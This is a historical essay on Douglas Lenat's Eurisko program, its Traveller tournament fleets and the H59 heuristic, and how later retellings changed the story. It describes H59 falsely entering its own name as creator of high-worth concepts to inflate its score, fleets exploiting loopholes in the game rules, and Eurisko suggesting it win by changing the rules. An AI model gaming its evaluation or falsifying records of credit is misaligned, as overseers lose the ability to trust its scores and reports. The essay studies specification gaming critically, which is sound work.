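Johnson writes that the heuristic had, "in effect", learned how to cheat. H59 did get credit it had not earned, but cheating usually means knowingly breaking a rule, often while hoping that nobody will notice, and there is no evidence of either here. Nothing in Eurisko prohibited a heuristic from adding its name. Lenat describes H59 as having one condition, that a new conjecture had a high Worth, and one action, adding its own name.

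"Learned" also describes the program better than the heuristic. Eurisko produced H59, and the scoring system then favoured it. Lenat does not report that H59 changed its behaviour in response to its score, or that Eurisko was searching for ways to raise Worth. He calls H59 and the self-deleting heuristic "bugs" (his quotation marks), and says H59 was "finessing" the evaluation mechanism.

H59 also did nothing to conceal its activity. It left its name on every conjecture it took credit for, and Lenat examined it because of its extraordinary score.

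## What did Lenat conclude from Eurisko?

Lenat's main conclusion was about how a program should store what it knows. He believed Eurisko had started to work once he broke its heuristics into pieces small enough for the program to change without ruining them. He also commented on the tournament wins and H59, but they had little to do with that conclusion.

### What the fleets taught him

In 1983 Lenat described Eurisko's finds as anomalies, lucky interactions between rules, and "unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers had not foreseen. He did not think it had discovered any principles of naval design. Most of the finds depended on the fine detail of the TCS rules, so he expected few of them to apply to real ships.

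The gaps in the game's rules did not bother Lenat, because his goal was to win the tournament, and he had even expected them to help. Any hundred-page model of the world has such gaps. Most players never explored them because they relied on analogies with real warfare, which led them to reasonable fleets that the designers had anticipated. Eurisko had no common sense, and Lenat thought this left it with few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like.

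Eurisko's lack of common sense was probably less of an advantage than Lenat suggests. His starting fleet and morning reviews introduced some of his own preconceptions, and the runner-up in San Mateo, who presumably had common sense, brought a similar fleet.

Right after this remark about common sense, Lenat jokes that Eurisko will have "arrived" when it first fails to win. He does not explain the joke, but he probably meant that a program with enough common sense to seem intelligent would share people's assumptions about warships, and so would enter a sensible fleet and lose.

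### Fields suited to discovery

Eurisko had done better in some subjects than in others, and Lenat tried to work out why. He drew eight conclusions about automated discovery. Four of them describe the sort of field he would choose:

| Condition | A field that meets it | A field that does not |
|---|---|---|
| People have explored it very little | Three-dimensional chip design | Set theory |
| The program can carry out or simulate experiments | Traveller | Exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth |
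| It is too large to search exhaustively by hand, but good ideas are not too rare | Chip design, where about one plausible device in 500 was interesting | Any field where one idea in five is good, or one in a billion |
| It has many useful heuristics and no good algorithm | Traveller | Propositional calculus, a simple branch of logic |

He also wanted a field with many kinds of objects and operations, and with heuristics for proposing ideas, judging them and discarding bad ones early. He thought the best fields for Eurisko were the newest ones, where there are no human experts and so any useful heuristic the program finds is a discovery.

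Lenat also thought that even researchers who only want to study how discovery works should avoid old subjects, because people have already found good ways to write down what they know about them, and a programmer will tend to build those in. AM, for instance, started with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item twice. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to a sum such as 3 + 3, so Lenat attached little significance to AM's later discovery of arithmetic.

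A program that experiments only in a simulator cannot get beyond the knowledge built into that simulator. Lenat wrote that a program given a simulator based on Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but not Einstein's. This limit did little harm in Traveller, where the rulebook defines the whole world. A program designing real warships this way could easily end up exploiting errors in the simulator.

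Lenat says that Traveller and chip design fitted his conditions best, and that they were also the two areas where Eurisko had found both valuable concepts and useful heuristics. He calls this "an admittedly circular argument". He had drawn the conditions from those same successes, so only work in new fields could test them.

Eurisko's results in mathematics show how hard the conditions are to refute. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful new kinds of slot. One heuristic was that it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute an inverse function, even if the program will use it only once. But Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggests that earlier mathematicians may have left little to find, or that he had organised the mathematical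 knowledge too rigidly. Each explanation matches one of his eight conclusions, and he could probably have used one of them to explain most failures.

There is better evidence that heuristics help a search. Lenat reports that in a simulation of biological evolution, animals hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. The heuristics linked changes that worked well together, so one generation could produce an animal with thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. He gives no figures and reports no similar comparison for the fleets.

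The chip work took about ten times as much computing as the fleets. With advice from James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, Eurisko found a simple device that computed two logical functions at once. Johnson also mentions a less practical find, a new memory cell that, by Lenat's account, would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist in it.

### Why short code mattered

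Lenat at first blamed AM's decline on a shortage of heuristics. By 1983 he thought its early success also needed explaining, and he attributed it to the close relationship between LISP and mathematics.

AM defined each concept with a piece of LISP code that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets checked that the thing was a set and that each of its members was also a set. AM could look for a related concept by replacing "set" with "list" in both checks, which gave a test for a list of lists, a concept that also made sense.

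Small changes to AM's definitions often worked because LISP can express many mathematical ideas in a line or two. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring short LISP tests, and that its success looked "much more like a fluke" when seen this way. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them produced good concepts less often.

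Lenat lists four possible remedies:

- new operations for combining and changing concepts
- new heuristics to guide those operations
- new slots, so that definitions would be short again
- help from a human expert

He had started Eurisko in 1976 to pursue the second and did not consider the third until 1979. In 1983 he thought the last two were the most powerful, but a human expert was of little use in fields that had no experts yet.

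Heuristics were harder to change than mathematical concepts. At first each one had two main slots, IF and THEN, and many of these held more than a page of code. Eurisko's attempts to modify them gave terrible results "time after time". Lenat looked for code that many heuristics had in common and gave each type its own slot. For example, many rules printed a message just before they finished, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the messages there. He could also shorten them, because the slot's definition covered the details they shared.

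He repeated this for other kinds of tests and actions until the original IF and THEN slots had disappeared. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko began to produce useful heuristics.

The new slots also recorded what each piece of code was for. The slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, for instance, held instructions for creating units, and Eurisko could predict that each new unit would take about ten seconds. Lenat says that with this sort of knowledge, the program could almost always make meaningful changes to LISP functions, whereas it almost never could when the code was one large block.

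A fixed set of slots would eventually have caused the same trouble as before. In the chip work, the Parts slot had once held only a few entries, but for some devices it now held hundreds. Eurisko had a heuristic for splitting any slot that held three times the average number of entries, and the program replaced Parts with narrower slots such as Gates and DopedRegions. Lenat says Eurisko defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. The rate was much higher in mathematics, at seven slots to 11 heuristics.

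All this reversed the priorities he had started with. New heuristics were important, Lenat now thought, but a suitable representation was "even more necessary".

The argument is plausible, but Lenat did not test it separately from the other changes he made in those years. Working with W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, he had also replaced AM's 243 heuristics with 50 more general ones. He could have tested the argument directly by writing the same heuristics in both formats and counting how many useful variants each produced, but he reports no such test. Short slots also did not guarantee sensible changes, since the faulty version of H12 came from changing one "and" to "or" in a slot.

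### Did representation explain everything?

Lenat and Brown presented *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* at a conference in August 1983 and published a 26-page version the next year, which also replied to Ritchie and Hanna. The new explanation had made them wonder "where the meaning really resides" in AM's concepts. If AM only altered code and a person recognised the result as mathematics, some of the meaning may have come from the person.

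At that point Lenat still planned to improve Eurisko. In a passage from the paper quoted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), he and Brown discuss the difficulty of getting knowledge into programs. Other researchers had concentrated on better tools to help people enter it. Lenat and Brown thought finding a suitable representation was just as serious a problem, and they were trying to get Eurisko to extend its own set of slots.

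Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, was not satisfied with this kind of after-the-fact explanation. In an online discussion, he called AM a success for its interesting and novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded or failed.

Kenneth Haase, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closest to doing such a study. He built Cyrano, which he described as a reimplementation of Eurisko. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) used "tightness" for the match between code and meaning that Lenat and Brown had described. He thought their analysis was correct but incomplete, because a program also has to keep that match as it adds new concepts.

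AM's first definition of multiplication was only one small change away from the concepts it started with, and its definition of divisors was five changes away. An exhaustive search would eventually have reached both. Haase was more impressed that AM had defined numbers and primes along the way, because these gave it new terms for making and judging later discoveries.

The number of possible concepts grows quickly when a program builds on its own results. AM started with 115 concepts, so an operation that combines any two of them has 115 × 115 = 13,225 ordered pairs to try. If each pair gives a new concept, the next round has about 175 million pairs. A program therefore needs heuristics to choose among them, and those heuristics must work on the concepts it has just made.

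Haase's main example of a failure was CANONIZE, the AM heuristic that led to numbers. It took two tests, a strict one p and a looser one r, and looked for a function f such that

r(x, y) is true exactly when p(f(x), f(y)) is true.

In AM, r tested whether two lists had the same length and p tested whether they were equal. CANONIZE found a function that replaced every item in a list with the symbol T. The lists (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both became (T, T, T), so any two lists of the same length became equal. Lenat renamed these lists of Ts "numbers".

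AM never recorded the more general fact that it had sorted lists into groups by length. AM used CANONIZE only once, and CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple ways of changing a list and could do nothing further with the numbers it had produced. Haase (1987), in a later paper also called *Discovery Systems*, concluded that a program's method of forming concepts must be able to use its own results as input, which he called "closure". Cyrano was to meet this requirement by treating each group, such as all lists with five items, as a separate concept.

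This partly supports Lenat's original plan to have heuristics improve other heuristics. Haase thought the plan had failed as a way of keeping concepts usable, and that Eurisko had ended up relying on general rules similar to those he built into Cyrano. But he still saw a need for heuristics that work on heuristics, because without them a program could keep generating well-formed but unproductive concepts.

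Cyrano was also a limited check on Lenat's published account. Haase wrote the first version almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko, and by 1986 he had reported that Cyrano got from operations on sets to numbers. The descriptions were evidently good enough to rebuild part of the mathematical work from, though this is not evidence about the fleets.

### From Eurisko to Cyc

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to give a computer the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, and he worked on it for the rest of his life. His 1983 plans for Eurisko were to concentrate on chip design and on discovering new slots, with no hint of the change.

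The Eurisko paper contains some of the reasoning behind Cyc. Lenat advised keeping discovery programs away from well-explored fields until they could match people's breadth of insight and sources of metaphor and analogy. He had also wanted Eurisko to guess what its users were like. For example, someone who writes *j* for the square root of −1 is probably an engineer and will be comfortable with long equations. To make many such guesses, the program would have needed a huge store of facts about people. It had very few, so Lenat was not surprised that it learned little about its users.

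Cyc was meant to supply that missing breadth. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd planned to spend a decade building a large collection of facts and heuristics about the real world. They hoped that programs could use it for common-sense reasoning and analogy, and so overcome two problems. Programs were brittle, meaning they tended to fail in situations outside their narrow field, and giving them knowledge was slow, a bottleneck that Lenat and Brown had also discussed.

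In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) turned this into a general theory. They argue in the abstract that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. They add that in unexpected situations it also needs to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with specific facts from distant subjects.

Eurisko's limits therefore explain only part of the move to Cyc, mainly the emphasis on breadth and analogy. Lenat and his colleagues also had in mind expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. The main lesson of the 1983 paper was that a program needs well-designed slots, which did not by itself imply that people should enter an enormous number of everyday facts.

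Lenat had spent years trying to make programs learn for themselves, so Cyc was a sharp change of method. Lenat (1995) explained that its builders had deliberately avoided "free-lunch tactics" such as automatic machine learning. Metz quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI."

Metz's 2016 profile also connects the fleets with common sense. Lenat recalled that Eurisko had once suggested winning the game by changing its rules, and Metz describes the morning reviews as a way of lending the machine a little common sense. In 1983 Lenat had presented Eurisko's lack of common sense as an advantage. The two views are compatible, since that lack could have helped Eurisko propose unusual fleets while making it worse at rejecting absurd ideas. But by 2016 Lenat had spent three decades on Cyc, which may have influenced how he remembered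 Eurisko.

Lenat's view of how people and programs should work together changed less. In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he described the goal of AI as "mental amplification", meaning that computers would extend people's mental abilities much as cars let them travel faster. This resembles his conclusion that neither he nor Eurisko could have won the tournament alone.

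### What he did not conclude from H59

In the 1983 paper, Lenat treated H59 as a bug and the protected code as the fix. He saw that similar problems could recur in Eurisko but did not present H59 as a warning about other programs.

None of Lenat's eight conclusions about automated discovery mentions H59, the heuristic that credited itself. One of them is that a program needs heuristics for judging its finds, and H59 would have been a good reason to add that the program must not be able to tamper with the judging. Lenat may have thought this was obvious, or that he had already solved the problem. Johnson took a similar view in 1984, introducing the self-crediting heuristic by remarking that any program has bugs to work out.

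It is unclear whether Lenat later drew a broader lesson from H59. He argued for Cyc on the grounds that programs know too little, but more knowledge of the world would not have stopped a heuristic from adding its name to a list.

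## How did later retellings change the story?

Later writers kept the outline of both episodes but changed details that explain what happened. In one version the slow, armoured fleet of 1981 is agile, and in another it is defenceless. Some retellings leave out Lenat's part in the work, and H59 was moved into the Traveller story. Accounts from the 1980s are mostly closer to the 1983 paper than later ones are.

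Johnson's 1984 article draws on that paper and on an interview with Lenat. The same year, Richard Forsyth described Eurisko in a book on expert systems, in a passage Kenyon quotes online. K. Eric Drexler cited Lenat's papers for the account in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology. Gladwell's *How David Beats Goliath* (2009) relied on Lenat's memory 28 years after the first win, and Metz drew on it again in 2016. The magazine *Technology Review* and Wikipedia have also published short versions.

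Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, keeps a public list of specification gaming examples that includes both episodes. She explains in *Specification gaming examples in AI* that she compiled it from several older lists. The community site LessWrong also retells the story in its user-edited encyclopedia entry on Eurisko.

| Claim | Earliest record | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| The main ships of 1981 | Lenat: slow and heavily armoured | *Technology Review*: agile. Wikipedia: lightly armoured. Gladwell: no defence and no mobility |
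| Number of ships | Lenat: 96 | Gladwell: a thousand |
| Computers used | Lenat: one or more | Gladwell: a hundred. Metz: dozens |
| How Eurisko got the rules | Lenat: 146 units added by hand | Metz: Lenat fed it the rulebook |
| Lenat's guidance | Lenat: a review about every 12 hours | Gladwell: no advice |
| Rival designs | Lenat: the runner-up had a similar fleet | *Technology Review*: nobody else had thought of it |
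| Origin of the self-deleting heuristic | Lenat: an ill-advised experiment | Forsyth: Eurisko noticed that human rules were better |
| Where H59 appeared | Lenat: in the work on heuristics | LessWrong: during preparation for the tournament |
| When the organisers would end the contest | Johnson: if Lenat entered and won again | Gladwell: if he entered again |

### What Johnson and Drexler kept

Johnson described the fleet accurately, saying that heavy armour made most of the ships slow and clumsy, and he quoted Lenat's 60/40 split of the credit. But he left out the runner-up, so his readers could easily think that only Eurisko had found such a design.

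Johnson also left out the loopholes. Lenat had written that the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules, and had added in brackets that he meant "the loopholes in the TCS formulation". Johnson quoted the sentence with an ellipsis in place of the brackets and did not mention gaps in the rules anywhere else. In his account, Eurisko won because it had judged defence to be more important than offence. That sounds like a general insight into war, which Lenat had said the fleets did not provide.

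Johnson also changed the purpose of the unhittable ship. He presented it as a secret weapon for use after an enemy had sunk everything else. Such a ship might have avoided defeat, but it could hardly have won, especially since Johnson called it "unarmed". (Lenat's word was "unarmored". The printed listing contradicts both, giving the Wasp thick armour and a missile battery.) In the final, Lenat threatened to put this ship in the line while his other ships were still afloat, so that they could repair and return. Without that threat, it is hard to see why the finalist gave up.

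Drexler was more careful about credit than most later writers. In the passage reproduced in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, he used the result to illustrate "the power of a human/AI team". He gave Lenat's percentages and wrote of "the Lenat/EURISKO fleet". He called the ships strange-looking but didn't describe them, so he had few details to get wrong.

Drexler made a small error in saying that Lenat culled designs each morning. Lenat wrote that he removed and rewarded heuristics. Choosing among designs would have given him a more direct part in shaping the fleet, though the difference is unimportant to a reader who only wants to know that a person helped.

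People quoting Drexler could easily leave out the percentages. In the 1995 discussion by Munn and colleagues, Munn quoted the book to a Traveller mailing list but started just after the sentence that divides the credit. A 1997 Usenet post included that sentence and printed the list of ships above it, so readers could see how much credit Lenat had claimed for himself and how much armour the ships carried.

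Members of the mailing list also corrected an error made there. One member, recalling an old magazine article, wrote that Eurisko's ships were all identical, so losing one only reduced the fleet's firepower. Mark Clark, who had the 1981 magazine, replied that the fleet had four kinds of large ship and two kinds of fighter. The first account was still a fair description of the 75 main ships, and the usual battle would have gone much the same way without the specialized ships.

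### A reason for the self-deleting heuristic

In a passage that Kenyon quotes, Forsyth writes that Eurisko "noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own", so it produced a rule to delete any rule made by a machine. Luckily, the first rule that Eurisko erased was that one.

Lenat reports no such observation. He blames an ill-advised experiment but does not describe it or say what evidence, if any, led to the rule.

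Forsyth's explanation could be right. Eurisko's records would have allowed one of its heuristics to compare Lenat's rules with the program's own, and the comparison would probably have favoured Lenat's. Forsyth might have heard this from someone who knew the project, or he might have filled in a likely motive to make sense of the story. He cites no evidence for it in the passage.

The added motive changes the lesson. Lenat used the case as an example of a strange bug, but in Forsyth's version, Eurisko sensibly judges its own limits and then acts on that judgement a little too literally. Forsyth introduces the episode by claiming that the program had a "rudimentary self-consciousness", expressed in rules about its own rules.

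The bug is poor evidence for that claim. A program with much awareness of itself might have noticed, before deleting anything, that the new rule was also machine-made and so called for its own deletion. Eurisko escaped because of the order in which it happened to delete things. Forsyth preserved this part of Lenat's account by keeping the word "luckily".

However, he changed how lucky the outcome was. Lenat wrote that the heuristic was *one of* the first to go. If it was the very first, Eurisko lost nothing else, but if it was the fourth, Eurisko had already lost three others, some of which might have been useful. Lenat does not say whether he restored any.

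Forsyth probably also put the rule into IF-THEN form, since Eurisko had dropped that format by 1983. The change is harmless and was reasonable in a book on expert systems, which commonly used such rules.

### How the fleet lost its armour

In the *Technology Review* version, quoted at the start of *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, Eurisko outmanoeuvres "lumbering battleships" with "agile little spacecraft". Both descriptions are wrong. Most of the opponents had fairly agile ships, while the main Eurisko ship had an agility of 2 out of a possible 6. It was smaller than many of its opponents, but at 11,100 tons it was not little.

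The Wikipedia article that described the 1981 ships as lightly armoured contains a similar error. One likely cause of both errors is confusion with the 1982 fleet, which was mostly fast and had no armour. Another is Johnson's description of the losing side in 1981 as having agile fleets of lightly armoured ships, which a hurried reader could have applied to Eurisko.

Retellings that make the fleet agile also change the reason it won, because they imply that Eurisko found a better way to move ships. The game offered few chances to do that. Derek Wildstar, who took part in the discussion with Munn and colleagues, complained that its combat system had very little manoeuvre. An admiral mainly chose which ships to put in the line or the reserve and which enemies to shoot at.

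Forum contributors took two attempts to correct the magazine. The first objected to the claim that nobody else had envisioned such a fleet, and pointed out that the runner-up had brought one too, but repeated the phrase "agile little spacecraft" and applied it to both fleets. The next person to reply used the 1981 listing to show that the ships that year were armoured, and explained that the fast ships belonged to 1982.

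The story of the defenceless fleet has a better source, Lenat himself, but departs further from the record. He told Gladwell that Eurisko had spent the money on an astronomical number of small ships with powerful weapons, no defence and no mobility. A single hit would sink any of them, he said, but there were so many that it did not matter.

Some of this is accurate. The fleet was slow, and it usually lost more ships than it sank in the first exchange of fire. Most of the 20 giant ships on the other side sank a Eurisko in that exchange, so Lenat had reason to remember that one shot was enough. The claim about having no defence fits the attack ships of 1982 much better. He seems to have combined two fleets in one memory.

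Going by the rebuilt design and the likely discount, the extra armour on the 75 main ships in the 1981 plan cost about MCr 260,000, or a quarter of the budget. The armour protected the ships from the many small energy weapons that opponents carried alongside their spinal mounts.

A small increase in losses could have changed the result. In the usual battle, 75 Euriskos faced 20 giants that each destroyed 0.75 ships in the first exchange. Under Lanchester's law, with the Euriskos' own firepower unchanged, the sides would have been even if each giant had destroyed

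(0.067 × 75²) / 20² ≈ 0.94

ships instead. That is only 25% more. Nor could Lenat have made up for missing armour by building hundreds of extra ships, because the limit was 100 and he already had 96. The "thousand" ships are in Gladwell's own commentary and not in a quotation from Lenat. Gladwell may have meant the number loosely, but a fleet of that size would have been illegal.

Eurisko won with a large but limited number of ships that were hard to destroy. The retelling in which the ships are defenceless wrongly suggests that it won by sacrificing huge numbers of them.

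This version has since acquired a scholarly citation. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a third-party list whose Eurisko entries closely follow Krakovna's, describes the program building a very large number of "stationary and defenseless ships". The entry cites Lenat's 1983 paper but gives the title of Johnson's article. Both of those texts contradict the entry, because they describe heavily armoured ships. The entry's wording is much closer to Gladwell's.

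The mismatch between Lenat's accounts shows that his late recollections are a weak source for the details. Some sceptics have also taken it as a sign that the story is mostly myth, but the ship listing is good evidence against that. The listing agrees with what Lenat wrote in 1983 about the size of the fleet, the 75 main ships and their heavy armour, and the game's publisher printed it without mentioning a computer.

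### Who did the work?

Gladwell writes that Lenat gave Eurisko no advice and did not steer it in any strategic direction. The claim about steering is defensible, since Lenat did not tell the program to build armoured missile ships. But the claim that he gave no advice leaves out his regular reviews, whereas Drexler had presented Lenat and the program as a team.

Some retellings also obscure Lenat's work by having him simply feed the rules into the computer, as both Gladwell and Metz do. A reader might imagine Eurisko working through the booklets on its own, but Lenat turned the rules into units by hand, so he had to decide which concepts the program needed and how to represent them. Johnson made this clear by explaining that Lenat provided descriptions of 146 concepts.

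Johnson, Drexler and Gladwell all leave out the starting fleet of twenty large ships, which makes the program seem to have begun with only rules. The omission also hides some evidence in Eurisko's favour, because the search began with a conventional fleet and ended with a very different one.

The number of computers grew as well. Gladwell has a hundred machines running for ten hours a night for about a month:

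30 nights × 10 hours × 100 machines = 30,000 machine-hours.

A hundred machines running ten hours a night for a month would total about 30,000 hours, roughly 23 times the 1,300 hours that Lenat gave for the Traveller work in 1983. The month and the ten hours a night are plausible, but the number of machines is not, since four or five machines on that schedule could have supplied the whole 1,300 hours. Perhaps Lenat was thinking of all the computers at the laboratory, or of Eurisko's work in other fields, such as the much longer chip project.

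Gladwell's figure overstates Eurisko's computing time, which makes the program less impressive as AI. In 30,000 hours, a designer could have simulated 10,000 battles of average length more than ten times over, and a crude search would have had a much better chance of working. Eurisko had 1,300 hours or fewer, so it had to be more selective.

Of the facts Gladwell leaves out, the runner-up's design weakens his argument most. His essay is about underdogs who win by ignoring conventions, and he attributes Eurisko's success to its being an outsider that had only the rule book to work from. But the runner-up, a human, had reached nearly the same design, so being an outsider may have helped Eurisko but was not necessary.

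Gladwell also changes what the organisers objected to. In his quotation from Lenat, they complained that it was against the spirit of the contest for weird, computer-designed fleets to keep winning. Gladwell then says they thought it was wrong to sink one's own ships. This suits an essay about people who break social rules, but Lenat's quotation doesn't connect the complaint to that tactic.

Lenat's defenders have also simplified his role. One contributor to *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* answers the charge that Lenat hunted for loopholes by saying that only the program did, and suggests that he may not have known the designs were exploits until someone told him. This is hard to believe, because Lenat had expected gaps in the rules to help him and explained the repair trick to his opponent in the final.

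Other late versions restored some of what Gladwell had left out. Metz describes Lenat adjusting the system every morning and adds that some of its suggestions were impractical or ridiculous. The LessWrong entry also mentions the morning checks, and says Lenat occasionally entered new heuristics as well as removing bad ones. Lenat does not mention adding heuristics in his own account of the reviews, so the entry may slightly overstate his part.

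Even a very short retelling can avoid most of these problems. *Found*, a forum post about the recovered source code, says that Eurisko "was used to create" its Traveller strategies. The phrase gives no percentages, but it allows that the person using the program contributed too.

### Did H59 join the tournament?

Lenat discusses H59 and the fleets in separate parts of the 1983 paper. Johnson also separates them, but a reader could easily connect his two passages. In the Traveller part of his article, he explains that heuristics' names gradually filled the MyCreator slots as Eurisko played. Much later, he describes a heuristic that put its own name in those slots "during one run", without saying what Eurisko was working on.

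The LessWrong entry did merge the stories. It first describes Lenat coding the rules of Traveller and checking the program each morning. It then says that some of the heuristics Eurisko discovered were like viruses, and that one inserted its name as the creator of other useful heuristics. The next sentences return to the simulated games and the victory. This order makes the H59 episode seem to have happened while Eurisko was training for the tournament.

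The Alignment Forum, a related site, carries the same entry. Its revision history shows that editors updated the passage on the source code after Lenat's death and fixed a misspelling of "started". The merged paragraph has the same wording in that history as in the current entry.

Eurisko kept its heuristics together and used them in several subjects, so H59 may have existed while the program was designing fleets. However, no early record connects H59 with a Traveller run. Readers of the merged version could conclude that a heuristic with a false score helped to win the contest, or that the fleets won through the same kind of trick, but neither conclusion follows from what Lenat reported.

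The comparison with a virus is also loose, because a virus copies itself and H59 only copied its name. The editors' claim that the trick would cause Eurisko to use the heuristic more often is better supported.

An older wording of Krakovna's list merged the stories in a different way. It described a "game-playing agent" that gained points by falsely entering its name as the author of valuable items. Someone who knew nothing else about Eurisko would probably think the program was cheating in a game and that the points counted towards winning. But the Johnson article cited in the entry describes a score inside the program. The entry also credited Catherine Olsson and Stuart Armstrong with supplying the example, so the story had reached the list through other people.

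The later wording in *Goal Misgeneralisation* is much better. The entry no longer mentions the game and follows Johnson closely: the program looked through its new concepts, found the ones with the highest worth and inserted its name as their author. The fleets have a separate entry.

In Johnson's article, a single heuristic inserts its name, while in the list the "Eurisko algorithm" does. If the program had recorded Eurisko as a whole as the source of the discoveries, the record would have been true. It was false because one heuristic listed itself as the source of discoveries made by others in the same program. A one-line summary can easily miss this distinction, and losing it removes the most instructive part of the case.

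The list's format causes a similar difficulty with the fleets. Each entry gives an intended goal, and the one for the tournament is that Eurisko should win while playing within the spirit of the game. The organisers may have wanted this, but Lenat's goal was simply to win. Since the list defines specification gaming by the human designer's intent, the fleets count as an example only if "designer" means whoever wrote the game's rules.
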